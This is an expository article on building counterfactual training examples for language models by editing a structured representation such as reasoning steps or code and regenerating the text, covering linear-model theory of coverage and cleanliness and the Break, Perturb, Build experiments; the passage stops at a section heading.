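# Counterfactual training data made by editing a structured representation and regenerating the text

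## Two ways to make a counterfactual training example

A counterfactual training example is a copy of an existing example with one chosen property changed and a label that fits the change. A negative film review becomes a positive one, or a subtraction problem becomes an addition problem with a new answer. Researchers in natural language processing use these copies to train and test language models. They can edit the text directly, or they can convert it into an explicit structure, such as a program or a graph, edit the structure, and have a model write a new text from it.

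### Why researchers want such pairs

A model trained on labelled text learns whatever features correlate with the label, whether or not they are relevant to the task. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight language models, of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They added a sentence of opinion to the end of each input. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones included the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect". On test data with the same pattern, the models' average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, was 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. When the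 researchers reversed the pattern, the average fell below 0.08, because the models were relying mostly on the opinion. Versions without fine-tuning dropped almost as far, from 0.95 to 0.11, so the fine-tuning data doesn't fully explain this reliance on the opinion.

Training on pairs of texts that differ in one respect should help. If the training data contains both a negative review of a horror film and a positive version of the same review, "horror" appears under both labels and predicts neither, so only the words that changed can explain the different labels.

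*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the term counterfactually augmented data (CAD) for original examples paired with minimally edited versions whose label has flipped. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk revised film reviews to fit the new label, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778. Two workers revised each review, and the places they edited overlapped by only about 25%, and less for long reviews, which shows that even people following the same rules do not converge on one minimal edit.

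Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to test data. A contrast set is a group of small, meaningful variations on a test example, which typically change the right answer. A model counts as consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model of the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the variations, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. Specialists wrote the variations, in most cases the people who had built the datasets. Most variations took one to three minutes to write, but a variation for syntactic parsing took fifteen.

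Gardner and colleagues advised against automating this work. They argued that paraphrasing is easy to automate, but that a program usually has to be able to do the task already in order to edit an example so that its correct label changes. Any automatic method has to address this objection, because a person or a program must know the new label.

### Editing the words

A token edit directly changes the words of a text, and can be made by a rule, a person or a model that fills in blanks. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 66 studies in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* and described a popular two-stage method. The program first finds the words that matter most to the label, using word frequencies, a parser or the sensitivity of a trained classifier. It then replaces them, for example with antonyms from a dictionary or with words a language model generates to fill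 the gap.

The survey defines a counterfactual as a text that flips a model's *prediction*, which is what you need to explain the model. For training data, the true label has to change as well, or the edited copy enters the training set with the wrong label.

Token edits work well when the property sits in one known place. Matton and colleagues could swap their opinion sentence by rule, with no risk to the rest of the input. When several words share the meaning, token edits work badly. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a laptop review that calls the trackpad "nice and smooth". Replacing one adjective produces "poor and smooth", which is neither praise nor complaint.

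Free rewriting means asking a language model to change a property of a text directly. It handles scattered cues much better than editing a structured representation does. For a second task, Matton and colleagues needed to change the gender of the person in a short biography, which meant altering pronouns, titles, first names and even names inside e-mail addresses. They had Claude Opus do the rewriting, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing. Claude Sonnet judged each result, and a failed rewrite got one correction. Five automatic checks followed, one of which accepted any rewrite between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original length.

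Prompts in other work include similar instructions. One prompt in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) forbids the model from changing anything else, even if the result sounds unnatural. In *ReverseMath* (2026), a program hides one number in a maths problem, and a model rewrites the problem to ask for that number, with instructions to keep the other numbers unchanged. The model may not follow such instructions.

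### Editing a structure

Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, took the other approach. They argued that software can reliably change a question's meaning if it first edits a structured representation of the question and then generates the wording. A small problem illustrates the method's four steps. *Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many pens does she have left?* The answer is 3 × 4 − 5 = 7.

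1. Parse the example. A model converts the question into an intermediate representation, meaning an explicit, readable structure that stands for the example's content. Here one line of code will do: `pens = 3 * 4 - 5`.
2. Intervene. A rule, a person or a model changes one element and holds the rest fixed. The minus becomes a plus.
3. Compute the new label. Running `3 * 4 + 5` gives 17.
4. Regenerate the text. Regeneration is the production of natural language (or, for a software agent, of actions) from the edited representation. A good result would be: *Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and buys 5 more pens. How many pens does she have now?*

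Geva and colleagues have a rule that makes this edit. It swaps "difference" for "sum" in one step of their representation, which is a numbered list of small steps. A question about how many more native speakers Hindi has than Kannada becomes a question about how many the two languages have in total. Changing that one word in the structure changes most of the sentence, which would be hard to do by editing tokens. They write the new question before they compute the answer, but the order doesn't matter because both depend on the edited steps and not on each other.

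To edit the pen problem at the token level, the editor replaces "gives away" with, say, "buys" and removes "left" from the end, where it no longer fits. This edit makes "5" ambiguous. In the original, "5" can only mean pens, since Ana has just 3 boxes to give. Once she is buying, it could mean boxes, and then the answer is 32. The editor must also work out the intended answer, 17, and write it in. A person can do all this easily for one problem, but a replacement rule applied to ten thousand problems will get some of it wrong without any warning.

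The third step addresses Gardner and colleagues' objection, because the program yields the label and nothing has to understand the new question to answer it. How well this works depends on the task. Geva and colleagues used questions about passages of text, and for many edits they could derive the new answer by rule. To turn a difference into a sum, for instance, their software looks for two numbers in the passage whose difference is the old answer, and it discards the example if more than one pair fits. Where no rule applied, a question-answering model worked through the steps. That model supplied about 6% of the answers on DROP but 62% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The objection still applies to those answers, though less strongly, because the model only has to answer one small step at a time.

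### Two ways for regeneration to fail

The program for the pen problem is exact, but the text generated from it may not match it. Suppose the model writes: *Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She adds 5 pens to her brother's collection. How many pens does Ana have?* Someone skimming the text might accept it because it contains "adds", but Ana ends up with 7 pens and the label is 17. This is an unrealized edit, a change made in the structure that the regenerated text fails to express. It does direct harm because the structured method produces a wrong label and treats it as certain.

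Or suppose the model writes: *Mr Okafor's shop has 3 crates holding 4 lamps each, and this morning a van delivered 5 more lamps. How many lamps does the shop have in total?* The answer really is 17, but the name, objects, setting and length have all changed along with the sign. These are off-target changes, which are unintended differences between two paired texts. One such pair does little damage, but if the addition problems in a training set are usually longer than the subtraction problems, length predicts the operation, and the method has replaced one spurious feature with another.

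Structured methods are especially prone to off-target change because the structure omits details of the original text. The expression `3 * 4 + 5`, for example, doesn't record that the word problem was about Ana and pens. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) turned word problems into code for SymPy, an algebra library, had a model modify the code, and then converted it back to text. They also tested a version that modified the wording directly. They made ten variants of each of 100 problems with each method and measured the distance in meaning between variants of the same problem, with 0 meaning identical. Variants made by changing the wording averaged 0.07 and kept the same characters and objects, while those made through code averaged 0.37 and had new people and stories. Yeo and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted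 variety, and some of the distance reflects bolder mathematical changes. But it is a defect if the goal is a pair that differs in only one respect. A pipeline can reduce the off-target change by giving the regenerating model the original text alongside the edited structure, though the model may then copy too much.

### What counts as a representation

Researchers have used quite different structures in the second role:

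- Lists of reasoning steps, as in Geva and colleagues' work, phrased in plain language with a logical operation attached to each step.
- Programs and equations, such as SymPy code, which a computer can run to get the answer.
- Constraints for an automatic solver, which Yeo and colleagues also tried; the resulting word problems read unnaturally, with details of integer arithmetic showing through.
- Computational graphs, which record how each quantity in a problem depends on others.
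- Meaning graphs, such as Abstract Meaning Representation, which draws a sentence as labelled relations between concepts.
- Semantic roles, which mark who did what to whom.
- Dialogue states, which record what a user has asked for so far, such as a cheap hotel for two nights.
- Plans and trajectories, a trajectory being the full record of an agent's actions and the results it observed.
- Structural causal models, sets of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and its own random noise.

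In much writing on neural networks, "intermediate representation" means the activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Some researchers edit those too. The structures above, by contrast, are separate from any network, and a person can read one and change a line.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that much language research uses the word "counterfactual" loosely. In the strict sense, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, answering a counterfactual question requires inferring something hidden from what actually happened before changing anything. For example, suppose Ana had 3 boxes of 4 pens, gave away an unknown number and kept 7. How many would she have kept if she had started with 4 boxes? To answer, we first work out that she gave away 5, then hold that number fixed and get 11. The original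 pen problem has no hidden quantity, so changing its sign is strictly only an intervention. Most counterfactual training data are of this simpler kind.

### What the evidence has to answer

The regenerated text may not be faithful to the edit. Crowd workers who checked samples of Geva and colleagues' output judged 85% to 90% of the examples valid, depending on the dataset. That rate is respectable for 2021, but it means at least one in ten examples was judged faulty. A cheaper test is the round-trip check, which extracts the structure from the new text and compares it with the intended one. This check can miss errors if the parser misreads the text. For example, if the parser also reads "adds 5 pens to her brother's collection" as a gain for Ana, the faulty question passes.

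Rafiuddin and colleagues propose using meaning graphs to check whether an edit changed anything else, rather than to make the edit, because they found that editing such graphs directly often produced unnatural or contradictory sentences. Their method rewrites the words, parses the old and new sentences into graphs, sets aside the part that was supposed to change, and divides the number of relations the two graphs share by the number found in either. A score of 1 means that the rest of the meaning stayed the same. Length and tone can still change, since these graphs mostly don't represent them.

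To test whether structured edits produce better training data, a study should compare models trained on them with models trained on token edits or free rewriting, using the same starting examples and the same amount of new data. A gain over the original data alone is weak evidence, because extra examples of almost any kind might have produced it. Yeo and colleagues' two pipelines come close to the needed comparison, and both use the same language model for generation. However, they differ in how they get answers as well as in where they make the edit. A solver computes the answers in the symbolic pipeline, while the language model has to solve its own problems in the other. A checking model found similar rates of valid problems in the two, so wrong answers probably do not explain much of any difference between them.

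## What theory predicts about training on edited examples

Most of the theory rests on one small model, in which a text is a short list of numbers and a classifier computes their weighted sum. Language is more complicated than this, but the model's equations can be solved exactly. The model also helps distinguish two faults that are easy to confuse: edits can miss some of the features that determine the label, and they can also change features that are irrelevant to it.

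### A linear model of an edit

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give each example a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features. Robust features, xᵣ, relate to the label in the same way in training and at test time. Spurious features, xₛ, may relate to it differently at test time. In the training data both groups follow the label, plus random noise:

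xᵣ = y·μᵣ + noise

xₛ = y·μₛ + noise

The vectors μᵣ and μₛ hold the features' average values in the positive class, and the negative class has the same averages with the sign reversed. The farther an average is from zero compared with the noise, the better that feature predicts the label.

The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this sum and the label, which are w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y). Here Cov(x, y) measures how each feature varies with the label, and Cov(x, x) measures how the features vary with one another. If the noise has variance 1, the solution reduces to w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²), where μ is the concatenation of μᵣ and μₛ. Each feature's weight is therefore proportional to its average, and nothing in the training data identifies which features are spurious.

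An edit adds a vector z to the example and flips the label from y to −y. Joshi and He choose the displacement of the robust features that makes the new label most likely, which is −2yμᵣ. This moves a positive example from around +μᵣ to around −μᵣ, the middle of the negative class. An ideal edit does not change xₛ.

Training on the originals and copies together removes the spurious correlation. In the originals, the spurious features have covariance μₛ with the label. In the copies, the same feature values are paired with the opposite label, so the covariance is −μₛ and the two halves cancel. The robust features have covariance μᵣ in both halves. Least squares therefore gives xₛ a weight of zero and gives xᵣ exactly the same weights as a classifier trained only on robust features. Much of the method's appeal is that it does this without anyone having to list the spurious features first.

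Suppose a classifier uses two robust features with average 1 and one spurious feature with average 0.5, each with noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature reverses its sign at test time. Without augmentation, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.5. The score for a positive test example then averages 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75, with a standard deviation of √2.25 = 1.5. This average is 1.17 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 87.8% of the time. With ideal edits, the weights are 1 : 1 : 0, the average score is 1.41 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rises to 92.1%. On data that resemble the training set, the edits slightly reduce accuracy, from 93.3% to 92.1%.

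### Edits that miss a robust feature

Real edits rarely change everything that affects the label. Joshi and He give the example of a sentence about two children eating. Changing "eating" to "drinking" would make it contradict the description it is paired with, as would changing "two" to "three". If the training pairs only change the verb, the number appears unchanged under both labels, just as a spurious word would.

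If the edits in the worked example flip only the first robust feature, the second has covariance +1 with the label among the originals and −1 among the copies, so its weight falls to zero, as does the spurious feature's. The weights are then 1 : 0 : 0. Accuracy is 84.1%, compared with 87.8% without augmentation, because the edits removed half of the useful evidence along with a weak shortcut.

The result changes when the shortcut is stronger. If the spurious average rises from 0.5 to 1, the unaugmented classifier drops to 71.8%, while the one trained on partial edits stays at 84.1%. The two perform equally well when the spurious average is about 0.66. Partial edits will therefore probably help against a shortcut as strong as the opinion sentence in Matton and colleagues' experiments, but probably hurt when the correlation is weak.

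Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a general condition under which incomplete edits do worse than no augmentation. It assumes that the robust and spurious signals have equal total strength, ‖μᵣ‖ = ‖μₛ‖ = 1, and that the spurious features are uninformative at test time. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and that of the ideal robust classifier. The squared length of the edited part of μᵣ is t, so t = 1 means that the edits reach every robust feature. In the published result, incomplete edits do worse whenever t is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

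The threshold of three quarters is too high because the proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data. With that term included, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − t) / (2(1 + t)), compared with 1/6 without augmentation. The two are equal at t = 0.5, so the edits have to reach half of the robust signal, but the proposition's qualitative point still holds.

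Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reached the same conclusion with a different method and called the effect myopia. They used Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way of separating two groups, and measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the ideal ones. In the setting of Proposition 1, their formula also gives a break-even point of one half. They expect the effect to be weaker in sentiment analysis than in inference between sentences, because a review has fewer kinds of feature that decide its label and an editor is likely to change most of them.

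The effect of the edits depends on how they are spread over the whole dataset, so no single edit has to change every robust feature. Suppose half of the copies flip the first robust feature and half flip the second. Each feature keeps half of its covariance with the label, the spurious feature keeps none, and accuracy in the worked example rises to 93.3%. This beats the ideal 92.1% by luck, because the fit gives the spurious feature a small negative weight, which helps when the test data reverse its correlation with the label. In a structured pipeline such as *Break, Perturb, Build*, the list of edit rules largely determines how the edits are spread.

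### Regeneration that moves the shortcut too

Joshi and He's worked-out cases all leave the spurious features where they were. Regenerated text often won't. Their equations extend to this in a few lines. Suppose that regeneration carries a spurious feature a fraction κ of the way to the other class, so that κ = 0 leaves it in place and κ = 1 moves it to the other class's average. The feature then averages (1 − 2κ)yμₛ in the copy, beside the label −y, which gives a covariance of (2κ − 1)μₛ among the copies. Averaging this with the originals' μₛ gives

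Cov(xₛ, label) = κμₛ.

A spurious feature keeps a fraction κ of its original covariance with the label. If the edits reach every robust feature, the weight on a single spurious feature, relative to the weight on a robust feature with average 1, is κμₛ / (1 + (1 − κ)²μₛ²). This is zero for a perfect edit (κ = 0). At κ = 1 it is μₛ, the same as without augmentation, because the edit has changed the spurious feature along with the robust ones and the copy is an ordinary example of the opposite class.

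The model thus distinguishes *cleanliness*, meaning κ near 0, from *coverage*, meaning edits that between them reach all the robust features. Accuracy in the worked example depends on both:

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits reach both robust features | 92.1% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Edits reach one robust feature | 84.1% | 79.5% | 74.9% |

Here coverage matters more than cleanliness, since even the dirtiest edits of both features beat the cleanest edits of one. This order depends on the shortcut being weak. With a spurious average of 1 it reverses, and full coverage at κ = 1 gives 71.8% while a clean edit of one feature gives 84.1%.

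In this model, an off-target change is harmful only if it correlates with the label, as length did in the earlier addition and subtraction problems. If regeneration makes all the copies 20 words longer, but the copies contain both labels equally often, length gets no weight. κ can also exceed 1 if the copies show a stereotype of their new class more strongly than natural examples do. The augmented data then contain a stronger shortcut than the original data.

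### Tests on sentence pairs and yes/no questions

Joshi and He tested the coverage prediction on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The edits came from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's crowd workers. Joshi and He sorted them by rule into six types. Lexical edits swap words for others of the same part of speech, "resemantic" edits replace short phrases, and the other four insert words, delete words, or change a number or a negation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model of the time, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. These are the accuracies on test pairs of each type, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

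| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or insertions helps a model on test edits of the same type but mostly hurts it on other types. In 11 of the 15 combinations where the training and test types differ, the model does worse than one trained on ordinary data. Resemantic edits transfer best, probably because replacing a phrase is a broad category that includes several of the other types.

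The evidence of harm is weaker than it appears in the table. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on ordinary examples gave worse results on average, and only training on insertions still did worse than that on other types. Training on lexical or resemantic edits did better than training on ordinary examples on every type. The 14-point loss on negation comes from a test set of 80 examples, although a 9-point loss remained across the resampled sets.

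Training with edits did little harm on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph. Training with lexical edits beat training on ordinary data on all five edit types in the test, and by nearly 12 points on resemantic edits. Training with negation edits lost 2 to 3 points on two types and gained on the rest. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, because a model trained on edited pairs alone did no better than guessing. The harm also largely disappeared in a further SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits. The model trained with insertions matched the model trained on ordinary data on negation, at 77.3%, and all three edit types gave better overall accuracy than no edits.

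The linear model accounts for this. If edited copies make up a share e of the data, a feature that the edits never touch keeps a fraction 1 − 2e of its covariance with the label, whether it is a neglected robust feature or a shortcut. That fraction is zero in a fully paired dataset, where e is 0.5, and 0.8 when e is 0.1. In the worked example, editing one robust feature gives 88.6% with a 10% share of edits, slightly better than no augmentation, and 84.1% with a 50% share. Joshi and He give a similar explanation, that the ordinary examples keep the model from overfitting to one type of edit.

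To test coverage more directly, Joshi and He held the training set at 1,400 examples, began with insertions alone and added one edit type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, the same task with more varied text, rose as they added types, and with all types included it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI data. They tried only one order, starting with the type that transfers worst, so some of the rise may reflect which types were added rather than how many. Above about 2,000 training examples, ordinary data did better. Joshi and He infer that the variety of crowd workers' edits grows more slowly than their number, which would also fit the null result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020).

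Cleanliness also failed. In ordinary SNLI data, a second sentence containing "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction, because the people who wrote contradictions often just negated something. The edited data strengthened this pattern, which corresponds to κ above 1. On a test that adds an irrelevant negation after each sentence, accuracy was 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training on edited pairs. On natural MNLI examples where a negation does not signal a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, but both models scored below 10% on the test for that bias, which is too low to show whether the edits made the bias worse.

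Crowd workers' habits may be part of the cause. *Competency Problems* (2021) examined the BoolQ questions that Gardner and colleagues' specialists had edited. Many single words in the original questions appeared with one answer more often than chance would explain, but almost none in the edited questions did. According to Joshi and He, a deeper problem is that an editor can change a meaning only by changing words, and those words then become cues. Editing a structure first doesn't remove this problem, since the pipeline still has to express the new meaning in words.

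### Noise as the source of shortcuts

An earlier linear model gives a different reason why classifiers use spurious features. In Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues' *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a hidden common cause z influences a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, and only x₁ influences the label. Least squares then gives x₂ no weight, even though x₂ correlates with the label, because x₂ adds no information about the label once x₁ is known.

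The spurious feature x₂ gains weight if the classifier receives only a noisy version of x₁, because x₂ carries some of the information about x₁ that the noise hides. With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, and extra noise of variance v on x₁, the weights are 3/(3 + 2v) on x₁ and v/(3 + 2v) on x₂. Without noise they are 1 and 0, at v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as v grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Text doesn't have this kind of noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect internal features, learned from limited data, have much the same effect. Directly editing x₁ breaks its link to the hidden cause, so x₂ no longer predicts the label and gets no weight, however noisy x₁ is.

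The account suggests replacing words with random ones to see which replacements hurt performance. Kaushik and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, on film reviews. When they randomised the words that human editors had changed, it lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they randomised the other words, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. This is the predicted pattern, but BERT, a pretrained network, showed only part of it. On Yelp, BERT lost 31.4 points when the edited words were randomised, but also 13.6 when the others were. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used a network's attention scores to choose the important words.

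The two models assume different causal directions. In Kaushik and colleagues' main case, the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and rates it. In Joshi and He's model, the label determines the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the writing, and spurious features receive weight even without noise. Kaushik and colleagues also analyse this second case and reach the same conclusion. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed that the causal direction also determines how to train a classifier to ignore an irrelevant property and what guarantees hold when the data change.

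For edited training data, the more important difference is that Kaushik and colleagues' model has a single causal feature, which the editor changes completely. Coverage therefore cannot fail in their model, so it can explain why edited pairs might work but not why they often don't. Their noise experiments show that the words people edit matter, but not that they are the only words that matter, and Joshi and He's results suggest that other words matter too.

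### Beyond the linear model

Joshi and He's model probably exaggerates the harm from incomplete edits because it assumes that evidence adds up linearly. If an edit flips one of two equal robust features, the copy is half positive and half negative, so its new label is little better than a random guess. In language, a single change is often enough to justify the new label. "Three children" contradicts "two children" however well the rest of the sentence matches, so only the number needs to be edited. Some of the loss in the worked example therefore comes from doubtful labels rather than poor coverage.

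A linear model also takes its features as given, whereas a pretrained network has already learned its own. It may represent a changed verb and a changed number the same way, as a mismatch between two sentences, so that training on one would teach it about the other. Or it may already use most of the robust features, which would leave little for the edits to add. Joshi and He found weak evidence for the second possibility. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was nearly the same after training on edited pairs (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with edited pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Both models predate 2020, so these results are limited evidence about current ones, and Matton and colleagues' experiments show that much newer models still rely heavily on shortcuts.

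Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, relax some of these assumptions by letting a program pick the passage to edit and pick the wrong one with probability α. In their main analysis, the wanted signal keeps a fraction 1 − α of its link with the label and the spurious signal keeps α, so the same mistake reduces both coverage and cleanliness. They then retrain the program on the augmented data and repeat the process. If the initial error rate is below a threshold, it falls with each round, down to the rate the program would have with no spurious signal. Above the threshold, the process settles on the spurious signal.

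Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, analyse reward models, which score a language model's answers and so steer its training. Each training pair changes one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model learns from the difference between the two answers. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for ideal edits, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so even thousands of unknown shortcuts require few extra examples. Learning from differences also changes the coverage problem. An attribute that stays the same contributes nothing to the difference, so the pair gives no evidence against it and doesn't help the model unlearn a shortcut it picked up elsewhere. In Joshi and He's setting, staying the same would count against a robust feature that the edits neglect.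 The theorem assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious attribute (κ = 0). Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their real edits break this assumption, as when a clearer answer is also longer, and they add pairs to compensate.

When labels are quantities, they can't be flipped as binary labels can, so each edited example needs a new value. *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (2026) proposes taking the original example's residual, which is its true value minus the predicted one, and adding it to the prediction for the edited example. If a model predicts 200 for a house that sold for 215, and 180 for the same house with one room fewer, the edited example gets the label 195. This is the correct counterfactual value if the true value is the sum of a predictable part and an unexplained part, and the edit doesn't change the unexplained part.

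*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) most directly tests whether such results hold without linearity. It studies pairs of answers that deserve equal scores and differ only in spurious features. Its theory no longer holds when a nonlinear representation mixes the robust and spurious features, so the experiment passed simulated features through a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the output. Choosing the tied pairs by the theory's criteria still helped. With 500 pairs, two selection methods gained about 7.5 points over training without selection, and also beat training on 1,500 unselected pairs. But the experimenters built each pair before the mixing, so its robust content matched exactly, which a model that generates text cannot guarantee.

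## Training experiments that edit reasoning steps and semantic roles

Two systems from 2021 parsed text, edited the resulting structure, regenerated the text and tested the output in a training experiment. Break, Perturb, Build edits the reasoning steps behind a question, and Tailor edits a sentence's semantic roles (who did what to whom). Between them they relied on BART, T5 and RoBERTa, pretrained models from 2019 that mostly had a few hundred million parameters, so their error rates are out of date. Researchers were still building on the designs in 2026.

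### From a question to numbered steps and back

Break, Perturb, Build writes reasoning steps in QDMR (Question Decomposition Meaning Representation), a notation that Tomer Wolfson and colleagues published in 2020. QDMR has 13 operations, such as selecting, comparing or grouping, and a later step can refer to the result of an earlier one as #1 or #2. Annotators wrote out the steps for about 60,000 questions, which make up the BREAK dataset. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) still uses the notation, describing how to solve a problem as a sequence of QDMR operations, for example select, project, group, superlative.

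Geva and colleagues trained two copies of BART on 23,800 questions from BREAK, one as a parser that turns questions into steps and the other as a generator that turns steps into questions. Take the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" In slightly simplified wording, its steps are:

1. founding year of the Hughes-Donahue Gallery
2. founding year of Art Euphoric
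3. the earlier of #1 and #2

An edit rule replaces step 3 with the difference of #1 and #2. The generator turns the edited steps into the question "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?" A separate question-answering model, RoBERTa-large, finds the two years in the passage, and code subtracts one from the other. If the passage gives 1988 and 1993, the new label is 5.

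The generated question in this example makes sense only if the Hughes-Donahue gallery is older than Art Euphoric, and the edited steps don't establish that. If Art Euphoric came first, the subtraction would still produce a number.

The table gives the number of finished examples that each of the six rules produced from the DROP development set and the share of a sample that crowd workers accepted as valid.

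| Rule | Edit | Source of the new answer | Examples, DROP | Valid, DROP | Valid, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | Adds a yes/no comparison to a question with a numeric answer | Compares the old answer with the added number | 56,205 | 97.2% | 98% |
| ChangeLast | Turns the last step into arithmetic or a yes/no check | Question-answering model | 85 | 55.1% | 84.5% |
| ReplaceArith | Swaps sum and difference | Two numbers in the passage that fit the old answer | 390 | 79.6% | – |
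| ReplaceBool | Turns "both are true" into "both are false" | "Yes" becomes "no" | – | – | 97.6% |
| ReplaceComp | Swaps highest and lowest | The other candidate in the question | 1,126 | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| PruneStep | Removes a step | Question-answering model | 3,425 | 82.4% | 85.8% |

The software discards many doubtful cases. It drops a ReplaceArith example when the old answer is below 10, because the original question may have required counting instead of arithmetic. It also drops one when the question-answering model returns the wrong type of answer for the next step, such as a name where the step needs a number.

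Some edited questions are left without an answer, but the edit may still restrict what the answer can be. If a question now ends in a subtraction, its answer must be a number. If an edit turns the difference of two non-negative numbers into their sum, the answer can't get smaller. Geva and colleagues derived 3,323 such constraints on DROP. An answer can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. They used the constraints only for testing, though they suggest training on them. UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained on many question-answering datasets, satisfied 83% of the upper limits but only 67.4% of the lower ones, which suggests a bias towards small numbers.

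The method only works on questions that take several steps to answer, so it can't use one like "Where was Barack Obama born?" It produced examples for 63.5% of the questions in DROP, 70.2% of those in HotpotQA, and 45.1% of those in IIRC, a reading dataset that contributed no questions to BREAK.

### Where the faulty examples came from

Three crowd workers checked each sampled example, and a majority vote decided whether it was valid. Validity was lowest on DROP, at 85%, among the three datasets. That figure averages over rules whose validity varies widely, and the rules were not sampled in proportion to the number of examples they produced. AppendBool produced 92% of the final DROP examples. Weighting each rule's validity by its output gives about 96% for the whole set, but about 83% without AppendBool.

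Counting AppendBool examples also makes model-supplied labels look rarer than they are for the other edits. The question-answering model supplied 6% of the DROP answers, nearly all of them for PruneStep and ChangeLast. Without AppendBool, its share is about 70%. So the software mostly computes labels by rule when the edit is easy, but edits that change the reasoning more mostly still need a model that can do part of the task.

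To find out how often parser errors led to invalid examples, Geva and colleagues inspected the decompositions of up to 30 valid and 30 invalid examples per rule and dataset. Depending on the dataset, the steps were correct in 89.5% to 92.7% of the valid examples and 75.5% to 82.9% of the invalid ones. At least three quarters of the invalid examples therefore went wrong after a correct parse.

Parser errors probably account for less than the remaining quarter, because a wrong parse often does no harm. About a tenth of the valid examples had one too. If the inspected examples are typical, a DROP question with a wrong parse had about a 23% chance of ending up invalid, compared with 14% for a question with a correct parse. At those rates, a perfect parser would have removed only about 7% of DROP's invalid examples.

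The later faults could lie in the edit, the wording or the answer. Validity is highest for AppendBool and ReplaceBool, where the new answer follows logically from the old one, and lower where a model has to find the answer. The extreme case is ChangeLast, which produced 2,398 questions on DROP known to need a numeric answer but only 85 finished examples. Workers rejected almost half of the examples they checked. This pattern suggests that the faults come from the answers, but ChangeLast also requires some of the largest changes in wording, so the generator may have caused some of them too.

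The validity rates don't measure faults in the wording of the generated questions. DROP lacks yes/no questions, so Geva and colleagues taught the generator about them using extra training pairs made from fixed patterns, with questions such as "If there were two touchdowns in the first quarter?" Generated yes/no questions can open with the same odd "If", yet workers accepted nearly all of them. An example counted as valid if its question and answer were correct, so a set of valid examples can still have a distinctive style that a model can recognise.

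### Large gains on the system's own test

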